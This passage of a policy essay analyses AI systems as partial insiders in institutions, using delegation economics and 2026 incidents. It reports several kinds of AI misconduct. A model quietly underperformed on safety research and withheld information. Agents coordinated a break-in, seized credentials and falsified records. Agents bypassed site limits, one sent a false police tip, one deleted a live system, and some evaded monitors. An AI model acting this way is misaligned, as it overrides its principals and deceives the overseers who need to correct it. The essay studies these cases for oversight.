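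Employers can raise α in ways that don't easily carry over to AI systems. In one extension of the model, the principal pays the agent enough that the agent always recommends her favourite project, but it isn't clear what the equivalent wage for an AI system would be. The threat of consequences is also hard to carry over. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contrasts a scientist, who knows that misconduct now can affect their own future, with an AI system, where the response to misconduct happens around the system.

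A principal can try to learn α from experience instead. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a policy under which an organisation treats AI as one of its decision-makers and adjusts the AI's authority as evidence comes in. This should work if the AI behaves the same way whatever the stakes, but much less well if it does good work on small matters and behaves differently on large ones, because early evidence will come mostly from small matters.

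An uninformed principal, such as the minister, can also refuse to approve anything until the adviser has ruled out the worst options, even if she doesn't know which project is best. This requires the adviser's information to be what Aghion and Tirole call hard, meaning that she can verify it without effort once she has it. Such demands are more useful for a payment, where the ministry can look up whether the supplier exists, than for a recommendation on foreign policy, where very little of the relevant information is hard.

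### Four AI systems compared

How much of an incumbent's position a deployed AI has depends heavily on its job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recommending an action from executing it, because a system that executes can leave no one a chance to review the action first. It also warns that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation. The scores below therefore rate what each system could bring about with ordinary permissions, not just what its instructions allow. They are rough judgements. The last row adds real authority, which an adviser can have even if it scores poorly on every other row.

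| | Chatbot advising a minister | Agent that issues payments | Model writing a laboratory's code | Copy outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal title | None | None | None | None |
| Control over execution | None | High, within its limits | Medium: it writes the code, people release it | None |
| Money and force | None | Some money, no force | Some computing power, no force | Only what it can earn or steal |
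| Survival by default | Medium | Medium | Medium | None: it has no post to keep |
| Influence over who comes next | Low | Low | High | None inside the laboratory |
| Real authority over decisions | High if the minister rarely checks | High for small payments | Medium to high | None |

The chatbot looks the least powerful of the three systems with jobs. *Accountability Asymmetry* warns that people easily miss how much changes when a model gets tools, because a chat window looks like conversation and delegation looks like control. But a chatbot can gain power even without tools. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole to AI advice and concludes that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs between them, while managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a minister may choose freely among three options that a chatbot picked.

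The payment agent acts first, and people check afterwards if at all. Aghion and Tirole call a human version of this "contingent delegation". The agent acts without approval, and the principal can reverse the decision but will do so only when she gains more than the reversal costs her. If recovering a payment costs a ministry £200 in staff time, the agent is almost unconstrained in making payments below £200, however many it makes.

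The agent's power is also more fragile than a finance director's, because outside platforms can shut software out. *Delegation Rights* (2026) observes that a person may have the right to use an account while the platform that runs it decides in practice whether software may act there on the person's behalf. If a bank blocked automated payments, the agent could no longer make them, and the bank wouldn't need to ask the ministry first.

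How much real authority a code-writing model gets depends on where people check its work. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), a human operator delegated the writing of a program to AI agents, along with much of the technical review. The operator still decided what entered production and kept production data out of the agents' reach. The operator concentrated control at the points where the agents' output would become permanent or have real consequences, and did not continuously inspect the code line by line. Adding another AI reviewer didn't remove the oversight problem, because the operator then had to judge how far to trust the reviewer.

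This is a decent arrangement, and it leaves the final decision to a person. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, though, that person has only formal authority unless they understand what they are reviewing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists what a reviewer needs: adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse. In an AI laboratory, the code may include the programs that train and test the next model. A system that writes those programs has some influence over its successor. This influence is the component that the other three systems mostly lack.

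The escaped copy scores worst. It may be very hard to shut down, but that doesn't make it an incumbent, any more than it makes a guerrilla band one. To get the powers in the table, the copy would have to break in or be hired. If it rented itself out under a false name and ended up handling a company's invoices, it would be a partial incumbent at that company, even though its developer would still regard it as a fugitive.

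No system in the table has legal title or force. In Chile in 1973, the officers had force and overthrew Allende even though he had legal title. The comparison with palace insiders is therefore weaker for these AI systems than for an army, but it would be stronger for a system that commanded weapons.

### Can a tool hold power?

An obvious objection is that software is a tool, and tools don't hold office. A ministry can't appoint a chatbot, and nobody calls the telegraph a partial incumbent in Weber's bureaucracy, although the state could hardly run without it.

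Aghion and Tirole's definitions partly answer this objection. Their subordinate has no formal authority but gets real authority from knowing more than the person who signs, and holding an office would not add to it. The telegraph had no real authority because it didn't choose the messages, whereas a system that reads 4,000 files and recommends one course of action does choose, in the sense that matters to the minister.

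A better version of the objection concerns aims rather than offices. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It compares them to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, which all process information for people on a huge scale. These systems have no intentions, though people have long talked as if they did, and they can do harm without them, as when a market ruins a town.

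The minister's payoff depends on α, not on whether the adviser wants anything, and α can be low because a system is pursuing its own aim or because somebody gave it a bad target. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that lets a management system set its own intermediate objectives. The system sends more police to districts with more recorded incidents. The extra police record more incidents, which confirm its predictions. Investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and no official can fully explain how the system made the trade-offs. Officials still review its output, but they have lost control of the city's priorities to a system that is working as its designers intended.

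But if the system has no aims, it is odd to say that it holds the power. Santoro thinks the discretion has moved to those who chose the objectives and the data. The Knight essay adds that if senior officials in China came to rely on reports written by language models, junior officials whose careers were at stake could slant the documents fed to the models. In both cases, people would be exercising real authority through the machine, and they would be the ones to worry about.

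So the objection succeeds against some systems and not others. A system that pursues its own aims across many tasks is a partial incumbent, even without a title or legal personality, but one that merely passes on its designers' choices is not, however large its share of decisions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were somewhere in between. Unlike libraries and markets, they kept pursuing a goal through an attack that nobody had asked for, but they showed no sign of trying to hold on to a position. Partial incumbency describes a system's means, so evidence about its motives has to come from elsewhere.

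### One system or many

Adding up all the decisions that AI systems effectively make can also mislead, because the total may not belong to any one actor. Aghion and Tirole's treatment of overload shows how this could happen. When a principal oversees several similar agents, the burden of checking depends on the total attention she gives them. Suppose a minister has 0.9 units of attention to divide. She can set E, her chance of learning enough to decide for herself, at 0.9 if she oversees one system, but at only 0.1 for each if she oversees nine. If each of the nine has a 0.95 chance of being informed (e), each will have real authority over 85.5 per cent of the decisions in its own area.

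The minister has now lost control of most of what her department does. But if the nine systems come from different suppliers and have no contact, none of them has gained control of anything beyond its own task. The payment system can't use the money it issues to protect the policy-drafting system, which could recommend a bigger budget for the payment system only by accident. El-Azm, by contrast, held all his powers himself, which was part of why they were dangerous to the assembly.

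Nine copies of the same model are a harder case. They are likely to make the same mistakes, and may all make them in the same week. In the Flash Crash, trading algorithms did so within half an hour. That could be very damaging, but it isn't joint action. To use their separate positions as a single incumbent would, the copies would need common aims and a way to coordinate, either by exchanging messages or by each reliably predicting what the others will do. The share of decisions that AI systems make shows how much control people have given up, but the danger of a takeover depends more on the largest group of those systems that could act together.

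## What access and information AI has inside institutions in 2026

The number of AI systems that could act together depends on where they work and what they can access. In 2026, the laboratories that build AI have given it the most access to their own work. Most governments have given it much less, although one has announced a plan that would give it far more than other governments do.

### Advising, deciding and executing

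AI laboratories give their newest systems to their own staff first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, defined as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper noted that Google had recently used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

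In this work the AI writes the code, runs the tests and reports back, and a person usually decides what to release. But this division of labor is shifting. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also uses the model internally, under various controls. The company's 2025 safety framework set that threshold, roughly, at a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Researchers with an assistant that good will ask it what to try next as well as how to code it, which brings the AI closer to making decisions.

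The US government mostly uses AI to advise officials, for example by drafting memos or summarising files. Some uses come closer to a decision, such as airport software that compares a traveller's face with the photograph on an identity document, but an officer acts on the result. The government's inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses across 37 agencies, over twice as many as the year before. That total is a poor guide to how heavily agencies use AI, since a small trial and a tool on every desk each count once. In August 2025, the government's central purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for one dollar.

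Military targeting is a more serious case. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. The resulting system, built largely by Palantir, combines data from many sources, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. The AI's role is advisory, since officers decide whether to strike. But *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps using the system could match, with about 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Each of the 20 has far more to judge, and Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that people with that much to oversee will check less of it. An officer may therefore still legally decide every case while doing little more than approving a list.

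In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced the boldest plan, to run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. The agents would carry out decisions and, in routine cases such as renewing a licence, presumably make them too. The deadline is in 2028, so for now the plan is evidence of how much one government is willing to hand over to AI.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, which is a reason to doubt such timetables. They still call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Deployment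 fits this rather well. Code is easy to test, and software firms have integrated AI most deeply, while a lot of government work is open-ended and ministries are slow to rewrite their procedures.

This argument is a good one about when the benefits of AI will arrive, but it is less reassuring about AI as an insider. An organisation can give an agent credentials in an afternoon, whereas redesigning its checks around the agent may take years. Slow organisational change could therefore delay the gains from AI and still leave agents working inside institutions under rules written for human staff.

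### Access without a break-in

An intruder who wants to misuse a ministry's payment system has to find a way in, obtain wider permissions, reach the right machine and send the money. If defenders have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing each step, the intruder would complete all four unnoticed 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). An AI agent that already issues the ministry's payments has only the last step left, so it would go unnoticed 70 per cent of the time. The real gap is probably wider, because one improper payment by the agent looks much like the thousands of proper ones it makes.

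Besides credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let a user into a system), an institution may also let an AI use its command channels. An AI that sends out a department's instructions already has the kind of position that Luttwak's plotters had to reach, and the people who receive those instructions have no reason to question them.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a threat model they call institutional compromise, in which an institution gives an AI agent access to powerful systems for economic or political reasons and the agent exploits or mishandles that access, causing significant harm. They compare it with a second model, the power-seeking agent, which escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money outside. Institutional compromise requires only abilities that already exist, whereas escape requires abilities that, in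 their judgement, AI systems had not fully demonstrated by June 2026. They would therefore fund the detection of institutional compromise first.

Their example is a defence ministry that uses an AI system to manage military supplies. The ministry gives it access to the inventory, procurement, transport and budget systems, but rushes and tests it too little. The system pursues efficiency, reroutes supplies according to its own assessment of threats, and starts to make purchases that commanders did not intend. When officials question it, its explanations satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding on its own. Six months later, overriding it would disrupt operations. The ministry discovers the damage during a conflict, when forward positions run short of supplies.

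The ministry authorised all of the system's access, so security staff would find no trace of an intrusion. Bollinger and colleagues suggest checking results instead, such as whether purchases are drifting towards fewer suppliers or budgets no longer match the stated strategy. Such records accumulate slowly. The scenario also requires six months in which no auditor asks a hard question, which is plausible in some ministries and less so in others. The scenario is hypothetical, and Bollinger and colleagues present their framework as exploratory. A small team developed it over 12 weeks, drawing on 14 expert interviews.

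A real case resembles the logistics scenario. In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent was assigned a routine bug fix and chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. As far as anyone knows, the agent had no goal beyond fixing the bug. The logistics system in the scenario isn't seeking power either, and it causes harm because its target differs from the ministry's interests. Institutional compromise therefore describes a system that has an insider's access but isn't plotting to gain power, though a system that was plotting would start with the same access.

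Stix and colleagues worry that a laboratory could unknowingly automate its research with a scheming AI, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. Research needs computing power, data and permission to change other models, so the system could accumulate all of these by doing its job. The threat model in one of Anthropic's risk reports also begins with an AI model that has access to powerful tools within an organisation.

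Being given access by an institution also has drawbacks for the AI. The institution knows which system it deployed, can log what that system does, and can revoke its credentials. OpenAI took one internally deployed model offline to build new safeguards after the model had worked around its restrictions. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses the episode at length. An intruder may leave defenders unsure whom to stop, but an insider AI is already identified, so its protection is that nobody sees a reason to check what it is doing.

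### Information that passes through the AI

A superior who relies on an AI for information may not know when to check the source material. The simplest example is an official who receives 400 pages and reads only the AI's two-page summary. The AI has then chosen which parts the official sees, and leaving out one awkward paragraph may be enough to mislead them, even if everything in the summary is true. The official could check the original, but would do so only if something in the summary raised a suspicion.

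Framing influences decisions at a later stage, when the facts are settled and an official has to choose what to do. The AI system that drew up the options can have real authority over the decision, even though the official signs it, because the system can rule out an option by leaving it off the list.

An AI that handles every case can also come to know the routine better than its supervisors do. After 10,000 invoices, it could know which amounts prompt a query, which reviewer approves everything on a Friday afternoon, and how long a complaint takes to reach anyone senior. Human clerks learn these things too, but each sees fewer of the cases.

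People who investigate AI systems have already run into the summary problem. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face break-in on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The evidence included more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work. The investigators couldn't read all of this in the time they had, so they delegated much of the reading to AI.

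Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught one. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks that will probably change. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. An AI analyst can therefore pass on the rogue agents' account to investigators even when it isn't sabotaging their work.

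In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents had also succeeded in falsifying the record of what they had done, always on a small scale. Honest systems can leave gaps in the record too. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work.

### Work that GPT-6 Astra left undone

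The best measurement so far of what a supervisor can miss involves GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that the model kept running into trouble on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. One project, an evaluation of sabotage by AI models, stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model.

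OpenAI then ran a controlled test and published the results on 4 November. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI prepared pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Graders scored each attempt against a list of items that the model couldn't see. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items under the safety label and about 16 per cent under the capabilities label. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

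OpenAI removed certain attempts and measured the gap again to find out what caused it. It used the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

| Attempts included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without recorded decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

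Most of the shortfall therefore came from attempts in which the model neither refused nor recorded a decision to hold back. Ethical doubt seems to matter, but the last row can't prove that it caused the poor work, because the tasks that prompt doubt may differ in other ways too. OpenAI's monitors, programs that look for misbehaviour in the model's actions and reasoning, did not flag most of the sessions researchers had complained about.

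The same thing happened in ordinary work. OpenAI examined how its employees used Astra in Codex, its coding tool, and found that Astra had explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11 per cent of capabilities requests. In one case a researcher asked for data that included a grading model's reasoning, and Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to say so. These percentages are probably a lower bound, since the test had shown that work could suffer with no such decision on record. Looking for doubt instead would catch more cases, but somebody would have to check every request where it appeared, which was 7.9 per cent of safety-related requests, or about 30 for every recorded decision to withhold.

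OpenAI objects to Astra's concealment, but doesn't think that Astra should have done everything it was asked. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and for many of these an open refusal would arguably have been right. A researcher who gets a refusal can argue, rewrite the request or use another model, but one who gets a poor result may conclude that the idea doesn't work. Luttwak saw a protection in officials who refuse improper orders, and it likewise depends on somebody hearing the refusal.

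Readers disagreed about how sinister the findings were. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their rules, and saw no grand scheme against alignment. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, replied that an aligned model would simply have told the user. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, includes both comments and takes a darker view, because a model that spoils safety research could leave its successors misaligned.

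OpenAI's data support roon's view of the motive. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which suggests excess caution, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety work. Nanda's point still holds, because the supervisor is equally uninformed whatever the motive. The gap also grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. On certain tests, one of the automatic graders in that stage had scored quiet underperformance above both refusal and full effort. OpenAI could not establish whether this was the cause.

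### The Hugging Face break-in from both sides

Astra used only what its supervisors had given it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no position there, but their position at OpenAI was more complicated. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. Flaws in the test gave many of them impossible tasks. Some of these agents looked for a way to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a service OpenAI had provided for another purpose.

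Coup-makers turn an institution's machinery to a new purpose, and these agents did so quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 agents had joined the message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 by 13 July. The agents divided the work among themselves. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

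These agents came from more than one model, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, but within a day they shared an aim and had a way to coordinate. An estimate based on an organisation chart may therefore be badly wrong about how large a group could act together.

The episode's secrecy made it look more like a coup than a rebellion. The attack had wound down by 12 July, a week before OpenAI's internal monitoring raised an alert, so the company learned of it too late to contest it. The agents needed support only from one another, and many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

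The agents understood the institution poorly, though. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, which an employee with a year's experience there would probably have known. The agents worked for days, and attacked another company, largely to get around the check they expected.

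The agents came closer to an insider's attack on 19 July. OpenAI says five of them built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. The Indian Express reports that during the roughly two-month episode, agents also obtained keys and credentials that exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. METR's investigators did not examine these events, which were outside the scope OpenAI had set, so the public must rely mostly on the company's account.

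Even on 19 July the agents did not have the full advantage of access. They were already running inside OpenAI, but no one had given them those computers or that code, so they had to get past barriers. They were more like a palace servant who breaks into the treasury than a treasurer who is allowed inside.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases on 9 October 2026. Its Claude models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, bypassed restrictions on public data, and got around limits on some of the company's own tools. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

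Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Most cases arose in tests, but in at least one, a company researcher was using Claude for ordinary work. Claude was an outsider to the agencies, with no more standing than any visitor to a public website.

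On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that handles live information. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

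The spam filter worked because the tip was anonymous and came from outside the department. If the department had used an AI to sort its tips and that AI had invented one, the invented tip would not have passed through the filter, and it would have appeared in a format that detectives were used to trusting. That would have made the same error much harder to catch, even though it was no more malicious.

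### Why the known incidents are mostly break-ins

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered agents deployed inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents had escaped from test environments, given themselves wider permissions, invented results and tried to hide what they had done. These incidents are few relative to the amount of work such agents do, but nobody knows how many others went unrecorded.

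Break-ins are probably over-represented in the record, because an agent that crosses a barrier leaves evidence, while misuse of permitted access looks like ordinary work in the logs. OpenAI learned about Astra only because several researchers grew frustrated enough to complain. Unrecorded cases may not exist, but the list of known insider incidents would probably be short whether such incidents were rare or common.

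Testing skews the record in the same direction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that cybersecurity evaluations reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. These evaluations are therefore unusually likely to produce break-ins, and are a poor guide to how often an agent that handles invoices will misbehave.

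Developers can also train against the behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. However, thezvi considers Astra highly aware of when it is being evaluated, which would make its perfect score less informative. OpenAI later found that Astra was also underperforming on safety research without telling anyone.

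### Evidence about intent

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the incidents of six months earlier. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. Her estimate is defensible if the distance to takeover is measured by how well agents coordinate and how readily they ignore their limits. Before July, few people would have expected 700 agents to organise an attack that nobody had ordered.

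Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was primarily an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents wanted a passing grade and acquired access as a means to it, which is a small instance of instrumental convergence. Thorstad's objection applies here, since an agent that breaks rules to pass a test has not shown that it would permanently disempower anyone to get what it wants. Earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July also suggest limited aims. According to Anthropic, Claude did not copy itself out of the company's systems or deliberately try to escape its test environment in any of them.

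Much of this evidence about motive comes from reading what the models wrote while they worked. OpenAI relied on these records when it found no strategy behind Astra's poor performance, but it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

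## Why a widely used AI is costly to remove

An institution that suspects one of its AI systems will seldom have proof. OpenAI had full access to GPT-6 Astra's records and still could not establish why the model did worse work on safety research. The institution has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to keep the system, and the more work the system does, the more disruptive it is to remove it over a false alarm.

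### A rule for removal

Suppose an institution thinks there is a chance q that a system is dangerous. If the institution keeps the system and it is dangerous, the institution loses L. If the institution removes the system, it loses C whether or not the system was dangerous. The expected loss from keeping the system is q·L, so the institution should remove it if q·L exceeds C, or equivalently if q exceeds C/L.

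If L is 100 and C is 5, any suspicion (q) above 5 per cent justifies removal. If staff then build more of their work around the system and C rises to 40, q has to exceed 40 per cent. Evidence that puts q at 20 per cent would have justified switching the system off in its first month but no longer does, although the system is no safer than it was.

Heavier use can also raise L, because a system with more access can do more damage. If L doubles to 200 while C rises to 40, the threshold is 20 per cent. Reliance therefore protects an AI only where the removal cost grows faster than the possible loss. In practice, people probably focus more on the cost, because it appears in this year's budget while the loss is a guess.

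A takeover would be such a large loss that the rule should favour removal on even a slight suspicion. With L at 10,000 and C at 40, a suspicion of 0.4 per cent is enough. But most of that loss would fall on people outside the institution that decides whether to remove the AI.

Suppose ten companies use the same AI system. A disaster would cost them 100 in total, shared equally, and removing the system everywhere would cost 5, or 0.5 each. If they decide together, they should remove it once q, the probability of disaster if they all keep it, passes 5 per cent. Now suppose one company has to decide alone, and the danger shrinks in proportion to the number of users. Its withdrawal lowers the total expected loss by 10q, but its own share of that benefit is only q. Since withdrawing costs it 0.5, it will act only if q exceeds 50 per cent. If removing the system everywhere would cost 40, each company's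 share is 4, and a company deciding alone would keep the system even if q were 100 per cent. The real problem may be worse, because companies that keep the system can take customers from the one that gives it up.

A government that can order many users to stop at once can, in principle, avoid this problem. The US government gave two such orders in 2026. Neither was based on evidence that an AI had aims of its own, so the cases are useful for measuring C but of little use for estimating how much suspicion a removal would need.

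### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either one. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, the chief executive of an Indian security firm said it had all happened within ninety minutes.

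The government was worried about misuse. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The withdrawal seems to have done little damage, mainly because the models were only three days old. The research and advisory firm Forrester judged in its note *Total Recall* that most companies had not yet built anything important on them. It warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life, when customers would have more work to undo.

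Opposition still formed quickly. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures two days after the shutdown, and two days later Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from the people who defend computer systems. They also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 all had the ability that had alarmed the government.

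SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who thought the letter's statements contradicted each other. The statements could be consistent, because other models could match Fable on one task and lag behind it on others. But in that case defenders lost only the difference between Fable and the next best model, a much smaller loss than the letter implied. Korman also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos even before the order.

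The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. To reach it, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to an older model. The removal rule leaves out compromises like this one, which reduce the danger with much less disruption than removal. They work better against a known technique for misusing a model than against a suspicion about its aims, because a classifier has to be trained to block something specific.

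### Seven months to replace Claude at the Pentagon

Users had Fable 5 for three days, but the US military had used Claude since 2024. For some time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to operate on the Pentagon's classified networks. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the phase-out began during a war.

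According to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the department's reason was that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave it no part in operational decisions. The dispute was about who controls an AI that officers depend on, and nobody claimed that Claude had aims of its own.

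When the Pentagon set out to remove Claude, the difficulty lay in everything that people had built around it. Exchanging one model for another is simple, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude for the military, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that three weeks into the phase-out, some staff who had used Claude to query large datasets were doing it by hand in Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had made for sifting data. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, the targeting system, because its workflows used Claude's coding tool. One contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months.

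A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were still using it to build new workflows, which would have made its eventual removal more expensive. A central order can settle who decides whether to remove an AI, but the people burdened by the removal still control how fast it happens.

The department's own rules for the phase-out roughly followed q·L and C. A memo reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* prioritised removing Claude from systems connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence, where the possible loss was greatest. It also allowed exemptions for critical work with no viable alternative, where the removal cost was greatest. The two categories could easily overlap, since an AI that does vital work and has no substitute can do the most damage if it is dangerous and is also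 the hardest to do without.

The cost of removal varied a lot between users. A Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven at all (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected minimal effects because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

Accounts conflict on how the Pentagon's use of Claude ended. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier. He added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude. On 5 October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But *Pentagon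 stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites several people familiar with the matter who said the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to call the change a success, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred the old arrangement.

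Even by the department's account, the removal took a little over seven months. It was affordable, and no one has reported a military disaster resulting from it. The delay would matter more with a dangerous AI than it did with Claude. Officers used Claude to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, and a misaligned system in that position would have had seven months' notice of its removal while still writing those briefs.

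A California judge ruled for Anthropic in August in a challenge to broader federal restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the company's supply-chain risk designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. That sets a low bar for q, and nearly every commercial AI system would count as a supply-chain risk under it.

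### The return of GPT-4o

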